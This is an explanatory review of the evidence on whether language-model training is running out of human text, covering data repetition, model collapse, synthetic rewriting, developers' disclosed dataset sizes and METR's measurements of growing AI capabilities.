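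The direct evidence of harm is weaker. The team could not afford to train models large enough to recognise repeated meanings, so it used exact copies as a stand-in, with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. The copies harmed the larger models more. But exact copies are the worst case, since a translation, for example, also teaches the model something about another language.

### Small tests that pick the wrong text

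Developers choose their mixture of training sources by training small models on many candidate mixtures and scaling up the best one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a case in which this method failed. For an earlier model, the company compared a mixture that was about half computer code with one that had much more science and mathematics. The science-heavy mixture did better on held-out science text at small scale, as expected.

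The company then trained a model on each mixture. Each model had 23 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and trained on about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led early on, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training and finished ahead, even on science.

Microsoft AI suspects that two science sources caused the crossing. Both were high in quality but repetitive and narrow, and together they made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. This explanation fits the work on repeated meanings, but it remains a hypothesis because the company does not report a run that changed only those two sources. The crossing is still valuable evidence, because few public experiments of this kind are nearly as large.

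A short test can also mislead because it repeats a scarce source less often than the full run will. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with plentiful web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a test one-sixteenth as long as the full run misjudged the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, because the Wikipedia articles had not yet been repeated enough to become less useful. When the researchers also cut the Wikipedia collection to one-sixteenth of its size, so that it repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, this correction made the estimate worse.

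Microsoft AI now makes a similar correction and caps each source at eight passes when searching for a data mixture. In the final 30-trillion-token run, the model trained on the mathematics text an average of 5.3 times but on only about half of the available general web text. At that scale, scarcity affected particular subjects more than text as a whole.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

The stock of 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates is between 750,000 and 3 million times as large as the collections Xu and colleagues used. Formulas that agree at small scale can give very different results when extrapolated that far. The formula from Xu and colleagues implies a loss of about 0.8 for a very large model trained on 300 trillion tokens, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. The curves that Kim and colleagues fitted to text from the same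 source level off at about 1.9, which is closer to choosing among seven.

The small models also have far more parameters relative to their text than commercial models do. The largest model in the masking experiments had 14 parameters for every unique token. Microsoft overtrained its model, which processed about 860 tokens for every active parameter. Its engineers used the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, along with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model's internal signals during training. Under the rule that Baron and colleagues fitted, weight decay should also be several hundred times weaker if text and parameters both grow a millionfold. Strong weight decay may therefore help mainly when a model is very large relative to its text, and few companies would want to sell such a model.

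Compute is a further obstacle. The one model that doubled the value of its text had seven parameters per unique token and trained on the text eight times. Training the same way on 100 trillion tokens of good web text would take a model with 700 trillion parameters and about 3.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 30 times the compute Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use.

These methods may be more useful for small, specialised collections, which are closer in size to those in the experiments. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained for several passes, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repetition, because the single model kept its original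 settings, and better settings alone had raised scores on the smaller collection by about four points.

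## Experiments with text written by models

A model gains much less from each pass over the same text after the fourth or fifth. Developers can also train on text written by a model, known as synthetic data, which is cheap and has no natural limit. A 2024 paper in *Nature* damaged the reputation of synthetic data by reporting that models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Later experiments found that the damage depends mainly on whether developers keep human text in the training data, and on whether the generating model restates human documents or invents new ones.

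### Model collapse

In the *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token passage in the collection and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that artificial text instead of the real articles, had it write another collection, and continued this way for nine generations.

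That first model had a perplexity of about 34, meaning it was as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher for the models trained on generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

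When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 covers an obscure subject, and a model generates 10,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the model has learned the proportions perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the new documents covers the subject, and then no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when each generation learns only from a fixed number of samples from the last, the process ends with every sample identical. Real models also learn imperfectly, which adds to the losses.

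The researchers then repeated the experiment with a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly. They concluded that developers would need lasting access to human writing, and that those who had crawled the web before model-written text spread would have a "first mover advantage".

### Keeping the human text

Developers rarely throw away human text when they acquire synthetic text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote an equally large set of new stories, and the next model trained either on those alone or on those plus all earlier stories. Error on held-out stories rose over the generations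 when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

Accumulating data also gives later models more text, so the team also tested training each generation only on synthetic stories, but on more of them each time. Error still rose, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" text was synthetic. The team found much the same pattern in a model that generates molecular structures. In a model that generates faces, keeping the original photographs slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

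For a simple linear model, the team proved why accumulation helps. If the squared error from the first generation's limited sample is 1, each later generation that replaces the data adds roughly another 1, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the text added in round i is only about 1/i of the collection and adds about 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

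Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. In one experiment with an image model, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and another cited it as evidence that collapse can be avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues judge that the worst outcomes depend on developers deleting their data after each model, which developers don't do, but they consider the loss of rare material a real danger.

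Keeping human and synthetic text apart is hard on the open web, because no detector reliably distinguishes them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed what happens when developers can't separate them. Their model is a bell curve whose centre and spread a program re-estimates in every round. Each round adds a batch that mixes fresh real data with samples from the latest estimate, without labels. The estimate converges on the truth exactly when the following sum, taken over all rounds, grows without limit:

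(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data so far)

With batches of equal size, the new batch's share after t rounds is about 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without bound, so the estimate converges. It also converges if the real share of each batch shrinks towards zero slowly enough. If that share shrinks as fast as 1/t, the sum levels off and some error remains permanently.

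Convergence can be very slow, however. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the centre improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, but above half it improves more slowly. In this model, if 90% of each batch is synthetic, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, instead of ten times as many. Filtering out model-written pages would therefore still greatly help a developer who crawls a web full of them.

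Other theorists have found cases where a little synthetic data does lasting harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies regression, which means predicting a number from other measurements. It shows that with as little as 1% synthetic data, larger training sets can stop improving the result, and that larger models can make the problem worse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. The results probably differ because the generator's errors shrink in some settings but not in others. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, fresh real data keeps correcting the generator. If the generator has a fixed fault, more of its output only repeats that fault.

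### Restating and inventing

Developers make synthetic text for pretraining mainly by having a model write something new on a given topic, such as a textbook chapter, or rewrite an existing document. In a lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, gave the example of a sentence about California's electricity. The rewrite changes the wording but keeps the state, the year, the 285 terawatt-hours generated and the one-fifth share from solar power. Rewrites can also turn a page into questions and answers, a table or a tutorial.

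*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at Meta by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic text. Rewrites alone were no better for training than the raw web pages they came from. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone.

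Invented textbooks did worse than rewrites. A model trained only on the textbooks had a notably higher loss than one trained on web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but its advantage seemed to fade in larger models. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks never overtook web text. The textbook mixtures showed the patterns that theories of model collapse predict, but the researchers saw no such decline with rewrites. The experiment used only one round of generation, so it does not test what happens over many rounds.

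Some of the benefit from rewriting may have come from cleaning up the text, because the web pages in this study were unfiltered and the prompt asked for clear, well-organised English. The comparison also did not count the compute used to produce the rewrites.

### A scaling law for rewriting

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, counted the cost. They extended the 2022 scaling law to predict the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, of which a share R are rewrites, starting from a stock of T human tokens:

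loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two parts are the familiar penalties for limited model size and limited training. E was a constant in the older law, but here it depends on the share of rewrites:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The researchers fitted the λ and ρ constants to their runs. The λₙ term grows as rewrites replace ordinary text, while the λₛ term shrinks as rewrites supply material that ordinary text lacks. The best share of rewrites is where the two effects balance, so it depends on the kind of text a developer wants the model to handle.

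F is the penalty for repetition, which the team took from Lovelace and colleagues. Rewrites reduce this penalty because they replace repeated tokens.

The computation for the whole process is

6ND + 4Nᵣ·R·D

where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter, the model that does the rewriting. The first term is the usual cost of training. Rewriting adds 4 FLOPs per rewriter parameter for each rewritten token, 2 to read the original and 2 to write the new version, on the assumption that both are equally long.

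Training a 22-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 22 = 132 billion FLOPs per token. If a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrites 32% of the training text, rewriting takes an average of 4 × 1.7 × 0.32, or about 2.2 billion FLOPs per token, which adds 1.6% to the training compute. A rewriter as large as the model being trained would add two-thirds of 32%, or about 21%. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the rewriter.

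Developers can usually stay near the lower figure. Kang and colleagues found that generators much larger than 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. Tramel cites work in which a 3-billion-parameter model did as well as one with 8 billion. He estimates that generating a billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip costs $14 to $35. At that price, a trillion tokens would cost at most $35,000.

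### Can a model surpass its rewriter?

Roberts and colleagues first assumed that human text was plentiful and computation was scarce. They used human text from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and rewrote it with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They trained small models with eleven shares of rewritten text, fitted the formula and used it to predict the best share for larger computing budgets. For general text, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. It rises partly because a rewriter of fixed size uses less computation relative to training as the trained model grows.

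The team then tested the prediction with four 22-billion-parameter models, at 33 times the largest budget used for fitting. Rewrites made up 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% of the models' training data. The 32% model did best on general text, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction.

It also predicted text better than its own rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. The table gives results for some of the sources in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

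| Text source | Trained on human text only | Trained with 32% rewrites | The rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Web pages in English (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Scientific papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| The forum 4chan | 1.162 | 1.023 | 0.952 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

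This is good evidence that a rewriter's ability does not cap the model trained on its output, but much of the result is due to the human text. The model trained on human text alone beat the rewriter on six of the sixteen sources, and adding rewrites raised that to ten. On average, the rewriter still did slightly better. The new model was also 13 times larger, which helps it learn more from human text than the rewriter could.

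The improvement on code has a different explanation. About a third of the average gain from rewrites comes from one source, which consists of programming languages. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code, whereas FineWeb-Edu contains little. When SmolLM2 rewrote web pages, some of what it had learned about code and mathematics evidently passed into the rewrites. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, and it depended on someone having already collected the code. For both code and mathematics, the best share of rewrites reached 100% within the range of budgets the team tested.

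### Rewriting when human text is scarce

Forecasts of a text shortage concern a developer that has run out of human text and has no stronger model to generate more. Roberts and colleagues simulated this situation with a fixed stock of 5 billion tokens of human text and models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model size, they trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens, so that it had almost no outside information. Its only other training data was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites from a stronger model, GLM-5.2, which taught it to follow instructions.

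They then compared repeating human text with mixing it with rewrites, using the same total computation for each, equivalent to 3 to 24 passes over the human text. Models trained only on repeated human text began to overfit after three passes. At every model size, the best mixture with rewrites reached a lower loss than repetition did with any amount of computation. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with the least computation to 71% with the most. At 71%, rewriting with a model as large as the one being trained adds nearly half to the computation needed for training.

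Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but on question answering, repetition alone remained better up to six passes' worth of computation. In the tests with plentiful text, rewrites helped less when the starting text was DCLM, another filtered web collection. These models were also extremely short of text, and the largest had fewer than two human-written tokens per parameter. Commercial models have far more, so they may gain less from rewrites.

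The rewriter doesn't have to use the same prompts throughout. Yu and Xiong's *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a system that trains the generator to find what a model has not yet learned from a fixed collection. The process has three steps:

1. Train the model on the human text and a first set of rewrites until it stops improving.
2. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the generator, rewarding it for well-written text, for staying faithful to the source document and for passages that the model would currently benefit from.
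3. Have the adjusted generator rewrite the human text again, add the results to the training data and return to the first step.

To estimate the benefit of a passage, the system briefly trains the model on a separate reference collection and measures how much its loss on the passage falls. A large fall suggests that a model would learn something similar from the passage and the reference text. The reward based on this measurement counted three times as much as each of the others, and the gains stopped after three rounds.

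Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of the text that compute-optimal training would require. The table shows how much new human text would have produced the same test scores.

| Model size | Human text available | Equivalent after repetition | Equivalent with SynPro | Gain over repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 times |
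| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 times |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 times |

The 2-billion-parameter model trained with the generated text averaged 58.6% on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 54.5% after repetition and 57.8% after training on 69.9 billion different human tokens. These averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the generator was learning to write text that resembled the tests. Its reference collection, FLAN, consists of instructions and responses, and many of the texts it generated were questions with answers. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the likeliest continuation of a passage, the model trained on new human text scored higher, 56.5% against 53.9%.

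With an untrained generator, the smallest model closed 39% of the gap between repetition and unlimited human text. Training the generator raised that to 79%. The untrained generator often made things up. When it turned documents into questions and answers, only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source, compared with 96.1% after training.

If SynPro's gain of 3.4 to 5.2 times applied to Epoch AI's effective stock, which already allows for repetition, it would delay the shortage by roughly 15 to 20 months, with data use growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. The lower end is the safer guess because the stock is tens of thousands of times larger than the collections in these tests, and the gain shrank as the models grew.

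### Rewrites and new knowledge

Models clearly learn more from human text when it is rewritten than when it is repeated. The experiment with 5 billion tokens is the strongest evidence, because the rewriting model had almost no other source of knowledge. If the rewriting model was trained on a larger or better collection, its output can also contain knowledge from that collection. This helps the developer who receives the output, but the knowledge still comes from human text that somebody held.

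None of these experiments tested whether training on model-written text can give a model facts or methods that people had not already written down. Programming is one of the likelier places to find such knowledge. Tramel points out that developers can run generated code, keep the new programs that work and discard the rest. A generated history of a medieval town can't be checked this way, and a model trained on it may learn the generator's mistakes.

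Rewrites also add less variety than their volume suggests. Kazdan and colleagues ran the same measurements of near-repeats in meaning on Recycling-the-Web, a collection of 44 million synthetic documents. Near-repeats began to rise sharply at about a tenth of the dataset size at which they do in ordinary web text. Ten rewrites of the same page add hardly any new meaning, so by the researchers' theory the most capable models should gain the least from them.

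Varying the form of the rewrites delays the problem. According to Tramel, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI found for its model Kimi K2 that ten different rewrites, each used once, worked at least as well as one rewrite used ten times. He also cites experiments in which models trained on a single style of rewrite stopped improving sooner than models trained on several. Even SynPro's output, which stayed close to its sources, was more predictable than the human originals. Yu and Xiong suspect that model-written text may always be somewhat less diverse than human writing.

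Researchers also still depend on human text from before chatbots became common. To limit model-written text in their human collection, Roberts and colleagues dropped every page from archive files dated 2023 or later. Anyone can do the same with Common Crawl's free archives, which weakens the first mover advantage that Shumailov and colleagues predicted. But the resulting collection contains nothing written after 2022, and rewriting older text cannot supply newer material.

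## What released models disclose about their data, and how fast capabilities grew

Developers who release downloadable models often publish a technical report that gives the size of the training run. Readers can use these reports to check Epoch AI's forecast, which assumes that the largest datasets keep growing about 2.7-fold a year.

### Disclosed training runs

The table uses figures from the developers' own reports, the newest of which are *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The last column shows how large a run in the same month would have been if datasets had grown 2.7 times a year since Llama 3.1.

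| Model | Released | Training tokens, in trillions | Forecast trend, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | About 40 | 33 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 15.5 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | About 30.5, including images | 69 |
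| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 89 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | June 2026 | 30, then 3.55 in a later stage | 105 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 124 |
| Beam | November 2026 | 23.8 | 158 |

The forecast held up well through the spring of 2025, when Llama 4 Scout was above the trend and Qwen 3 was on it. No later run in the table is larger than Llama 4 Scout's. The trend reached about 114 trillion tokens in July 2026, but the largest runs disclosed that year were less than a third of that.

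Disclosed training runs roughly doubled in size in the 21 months between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, growing about 1.5 times a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock, in mid-2031. That is about three years later than Epoch AI's most likely date but within its range of 2026 to 2032. They would use up the stock in late 2028 if it is only 100 trillion tokens, and in spring 2034 if it is 1,000 trillion.

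The date the stock runs out also depends on which two models are used to measure growth. DeepSeek's training runs grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year from V3 to V4-Pro, and continuing at that rate would exhaust the stock around the end of 2029. Measured from Llama 4 Scout instead, disclosed runs haven't grown.

A large token count doesn't necessarily mean a strong model. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens but the larger Llama 4 Maverick on only about 22 trillion. Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for every Qwen 3 model, including one with 0.6 billion parameters, which therefore got 60,000 tokens per parameter. Training a small model on extra tokens takes little compute, so some of the largest counts reflect heavy overtraining.

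### New text, repeated text and different tokens

Most reports give only the total number of tokens a model processed, which counts a page again each time training repeats it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also gives the amount of unique text.

| Kind of text | Unique tokens, in trillions | Tokens trained on, in trillions | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 5.5 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
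| Web pages in other languages | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Computer code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 13.7 | 23.8 | 1.7 |

The effective stock already allows for about three passes over the data, so it should be compared with the total of 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens are about a seventh of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of good text that Epoch AI believes exist.

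Beam's developers repeated code more than twice while leaving almost 30% of their foreign-language web text unused. Microsoft AI similarly repeated mathematics and left much of its general web text unused. Good code and mathematics may be scarcer than ordinary prose, or developers may want more of them. When Microsoft AI compares candidate models during pretraining, coding tests count for half of the combined score, science and mathematics for 35%, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%. A developer with those priorities would repeat code even if plenty of other text remained.

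Token counts from different developers also measure slightly different things. Motif 3 uses a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) that packs more text into each token. Its developers estimate that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they compared. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, some of which represent images. Microsoft AI trains on Wikipedia's raw markup, which takes about three times as much space as the cleaned text, because it found that models learned more from the markup. A difference of 20% or 30% between two reports therefore means little, but these differences in counting can't explain a threefold gap from the forecast.

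### How much of the text is synthetic

If human text were running short, developers would be expected to use more synthetic data. Their reports show no common direction.

| Model | Training tokens, in trillions | Synthetic tokens, in trillions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | About 10 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 17 | More than 8 | Nearly half |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 25 | Up to 2.5 | Up to 10% |
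| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 15.6 | None | 0% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | 30 | None | 0% |

Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, has the highest synthetic share. Its training mixture was 40% newly generated text and 15% rewritten web pages. Phi-4 trained on only about 10 trillion tokens, when other developers had already found 15 trillion or more, so a shortage of human text can't be the main reason it used so much synthetic data.

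*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of selected web text and synthetic data. The synthetic part includes about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion in various languages and 0.8 trillion of code. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used an Alibaba model and five prompts to rewrite pages from 110 releases of Common Crawl, producing 2.1 trillion tokens. The 2.5 trillion in the table also includes text that NVIDIA selected rather than generated. For both models, the figures count the text produced, and the share is only approximate because developers can use some text more often than the rest.

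Synthetic text also spreads from one developer to another. NVIDIA publishes many of its Nemotron collections, and about 70% of the text that trained Motif 3 came from Nemotron data. A developer that starts from such a collection may train on synthetic rewrites without generating any itself. This makes it harder to measure how much of a model's training data is synthetic, but it also saves smaller companies from having to crawl and clean the web themselves.

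### A model trained on human text

Microsoft has models at both ends of the table. Eighteen months after Phi-4, its Microsoft AI division pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 without adding any model-written text and tried to remove such text from the pages it collected. Its engineers argue that a model learns a skill faster by copying it from another model, but that this makes later reinforcement learning less robust.

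The company describes its sources in unusual detail. It collected web pages with its own crawler and from Common Crawl, and added PDFs, public code from GitHub, books, academic journals and news. It also bought datasets from outside suppliers after checking who owned them and what the licences allowed. The newest web pages date from September 2025, the newest code from June 2025 and the newest books and journals from March 2026.

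Microsoft AI lists several kinds of material that it left out:

- Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website states which automated crawlers may read it.
- It excluded sites on the US Trade Representative's Notorious Markets list, which names marketplaces accused of piracy and counterfeiting.
- It used no ready-made public training collections and blocked Hugging Face, a site where researchers share them, partly because such sites contain the answers to common tests.
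- It did not pretrain on private customer data or data from Microsoft products, except where users had opted in or an agreement covered the use.

It then removed duplicates in several stages. The first removed exact and near-exact copies, and the next removed pages generated from a template, such as calculator sites with thousands of arithmetic tables. A small model then grouped documents with the same meaning, such as the many independent solutions to one standard programming exercise, and the engineers kept only a few from each group. They report that removing repetition consistently improved both text prediction and later reasoning scores.

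The resulting model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a range of tests. It scored 97% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming problems. So in mid-2026 a developer could still reach roughly that level without synthetic pretraining data and while obeying websites' requests not to be crawled. But Microsoft AI does not name all its datasets or suppliers, for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result depends on text it bought.

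### How fast capabilities grew

Disclosed datasets grew slowly after mid-2025, but models improved faster than before. The most widely used measure of this improvement is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.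 On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Annual growth has therefore risen from a little over threefold to about tenfold. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

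The speed of growth is more certain than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

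How much improvement a tenfold longer horizon represents depends on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent growth, because the best models' horizons had passed half an hour by March 2025.

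Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% reliability, estimated from general test scores, with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates predicted. METR's trend is therefore better evidence of progress on well-defined technical problems than on work in general.

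### The laboratories that disclose least

METR mainly measures the time horizons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which disclose very little about the size of their datasets. The known dataset sizes come mostly from other companies. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, "more than 10 trillion" text tokens, could mean 12 trillion or 120 trillion. The largest datasets may therefore have kept growing at the forecast rate without outsiders knowing.

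These companies guard other technical details just as closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. A laboratory with that policy has little reason to publish the size of its training data.

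A leading laboratory could already have used up the effective stock if it overtrained heavily. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, so its 33 trillion tokens come to about 670 per active parameter. At the same ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with about 445 billion active parameters and take

6 × (445 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

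This is about a thirtieth of the computation that a compute-optimal model would need to use the whole stock. OpenAI could have attempted such a run at the start of 2025, if the estimate that it had 500,000 chips then is right. The model would cost about nine times as much per token to run as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is a strong reason not to build it.

DeepSeek's results suggest that any undisclosed extra training text gives closed models only a modest advantage. DeepSeek estimates that its model, trained on 33 trillion tokens, trails the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning. If those models were trained on several times as much text, the extra text put them at most about six months ahead on such tasks. Their lead may be larger in factual knowledge, where DeepSeek reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is still ahead.

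### What improved instead

Much of the recent progress at the companies that publish their methods comes from more training on reasoning, better data and more computation for each answer.

Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning on graded tasks. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 to specialise in areas like mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each learned from a small set of good examples and then from scored attempts. To merge the specialists, DeepSeek had a single model write its own answers and adjusted it towards what the relevant specialist would have written. Microsoft AI also trained and combined three specialists, starting from a model that had seen no examples of written-out reasoning. Because this training uses little human text, developers could expand it without larger datasets.

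Better data probably helped too, though DeepSeek's results don't isolate its effect. DeepSeek removed web pages that software had produced in bulk, prioritized long documents such as scientific papers, and added records of AI agents at work. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, activates 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion in the older V3.2, but it outperformed V3.2 on 17 of the 24 tests that DeepSeek ran before post-training. DeepSeek attributes this to a combination of changes in the model's design, data and training method. V4-Flash also trained on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the original V3.

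The two V4 models provide a rare test of whether text is the limit, because they trained on almost the same amount.

| Test, before post-training | V4-Flash, 13 billion active parameters | V4-Pro, 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| FACTS Parametric (factual knowledge) | 33.9% | 62.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 68.3% | 73.5% |
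| MATH (competition mathematics) | 57.4% | 64.5% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 56.8% | 59.2% |

The larger model answered nearly twice as many factual questions correctly as V4-Flash. Evidently the limit was not the text, which contained many facts that V4-Flash was too small to retain. The gains in mathematics and programming were smaller, so a shortage of good text in those subjects is still possible.

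Computation per token explains only part of the growth in capability. V4-Pro uses about a third more per token than V3 did, but only about an eighth as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and its whole pretraining run took roughly a quarter of Llama's computation. The larger change comes after training, in how much a model reasons before it answers a question. DeepSeek offers three settings for this. At the highest, V4-Flash performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests, though it lags V4-Pro in factual knowledge.

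AI systems now also help develop their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the idea that a data shortage is already slowing Anthropic, although outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence.

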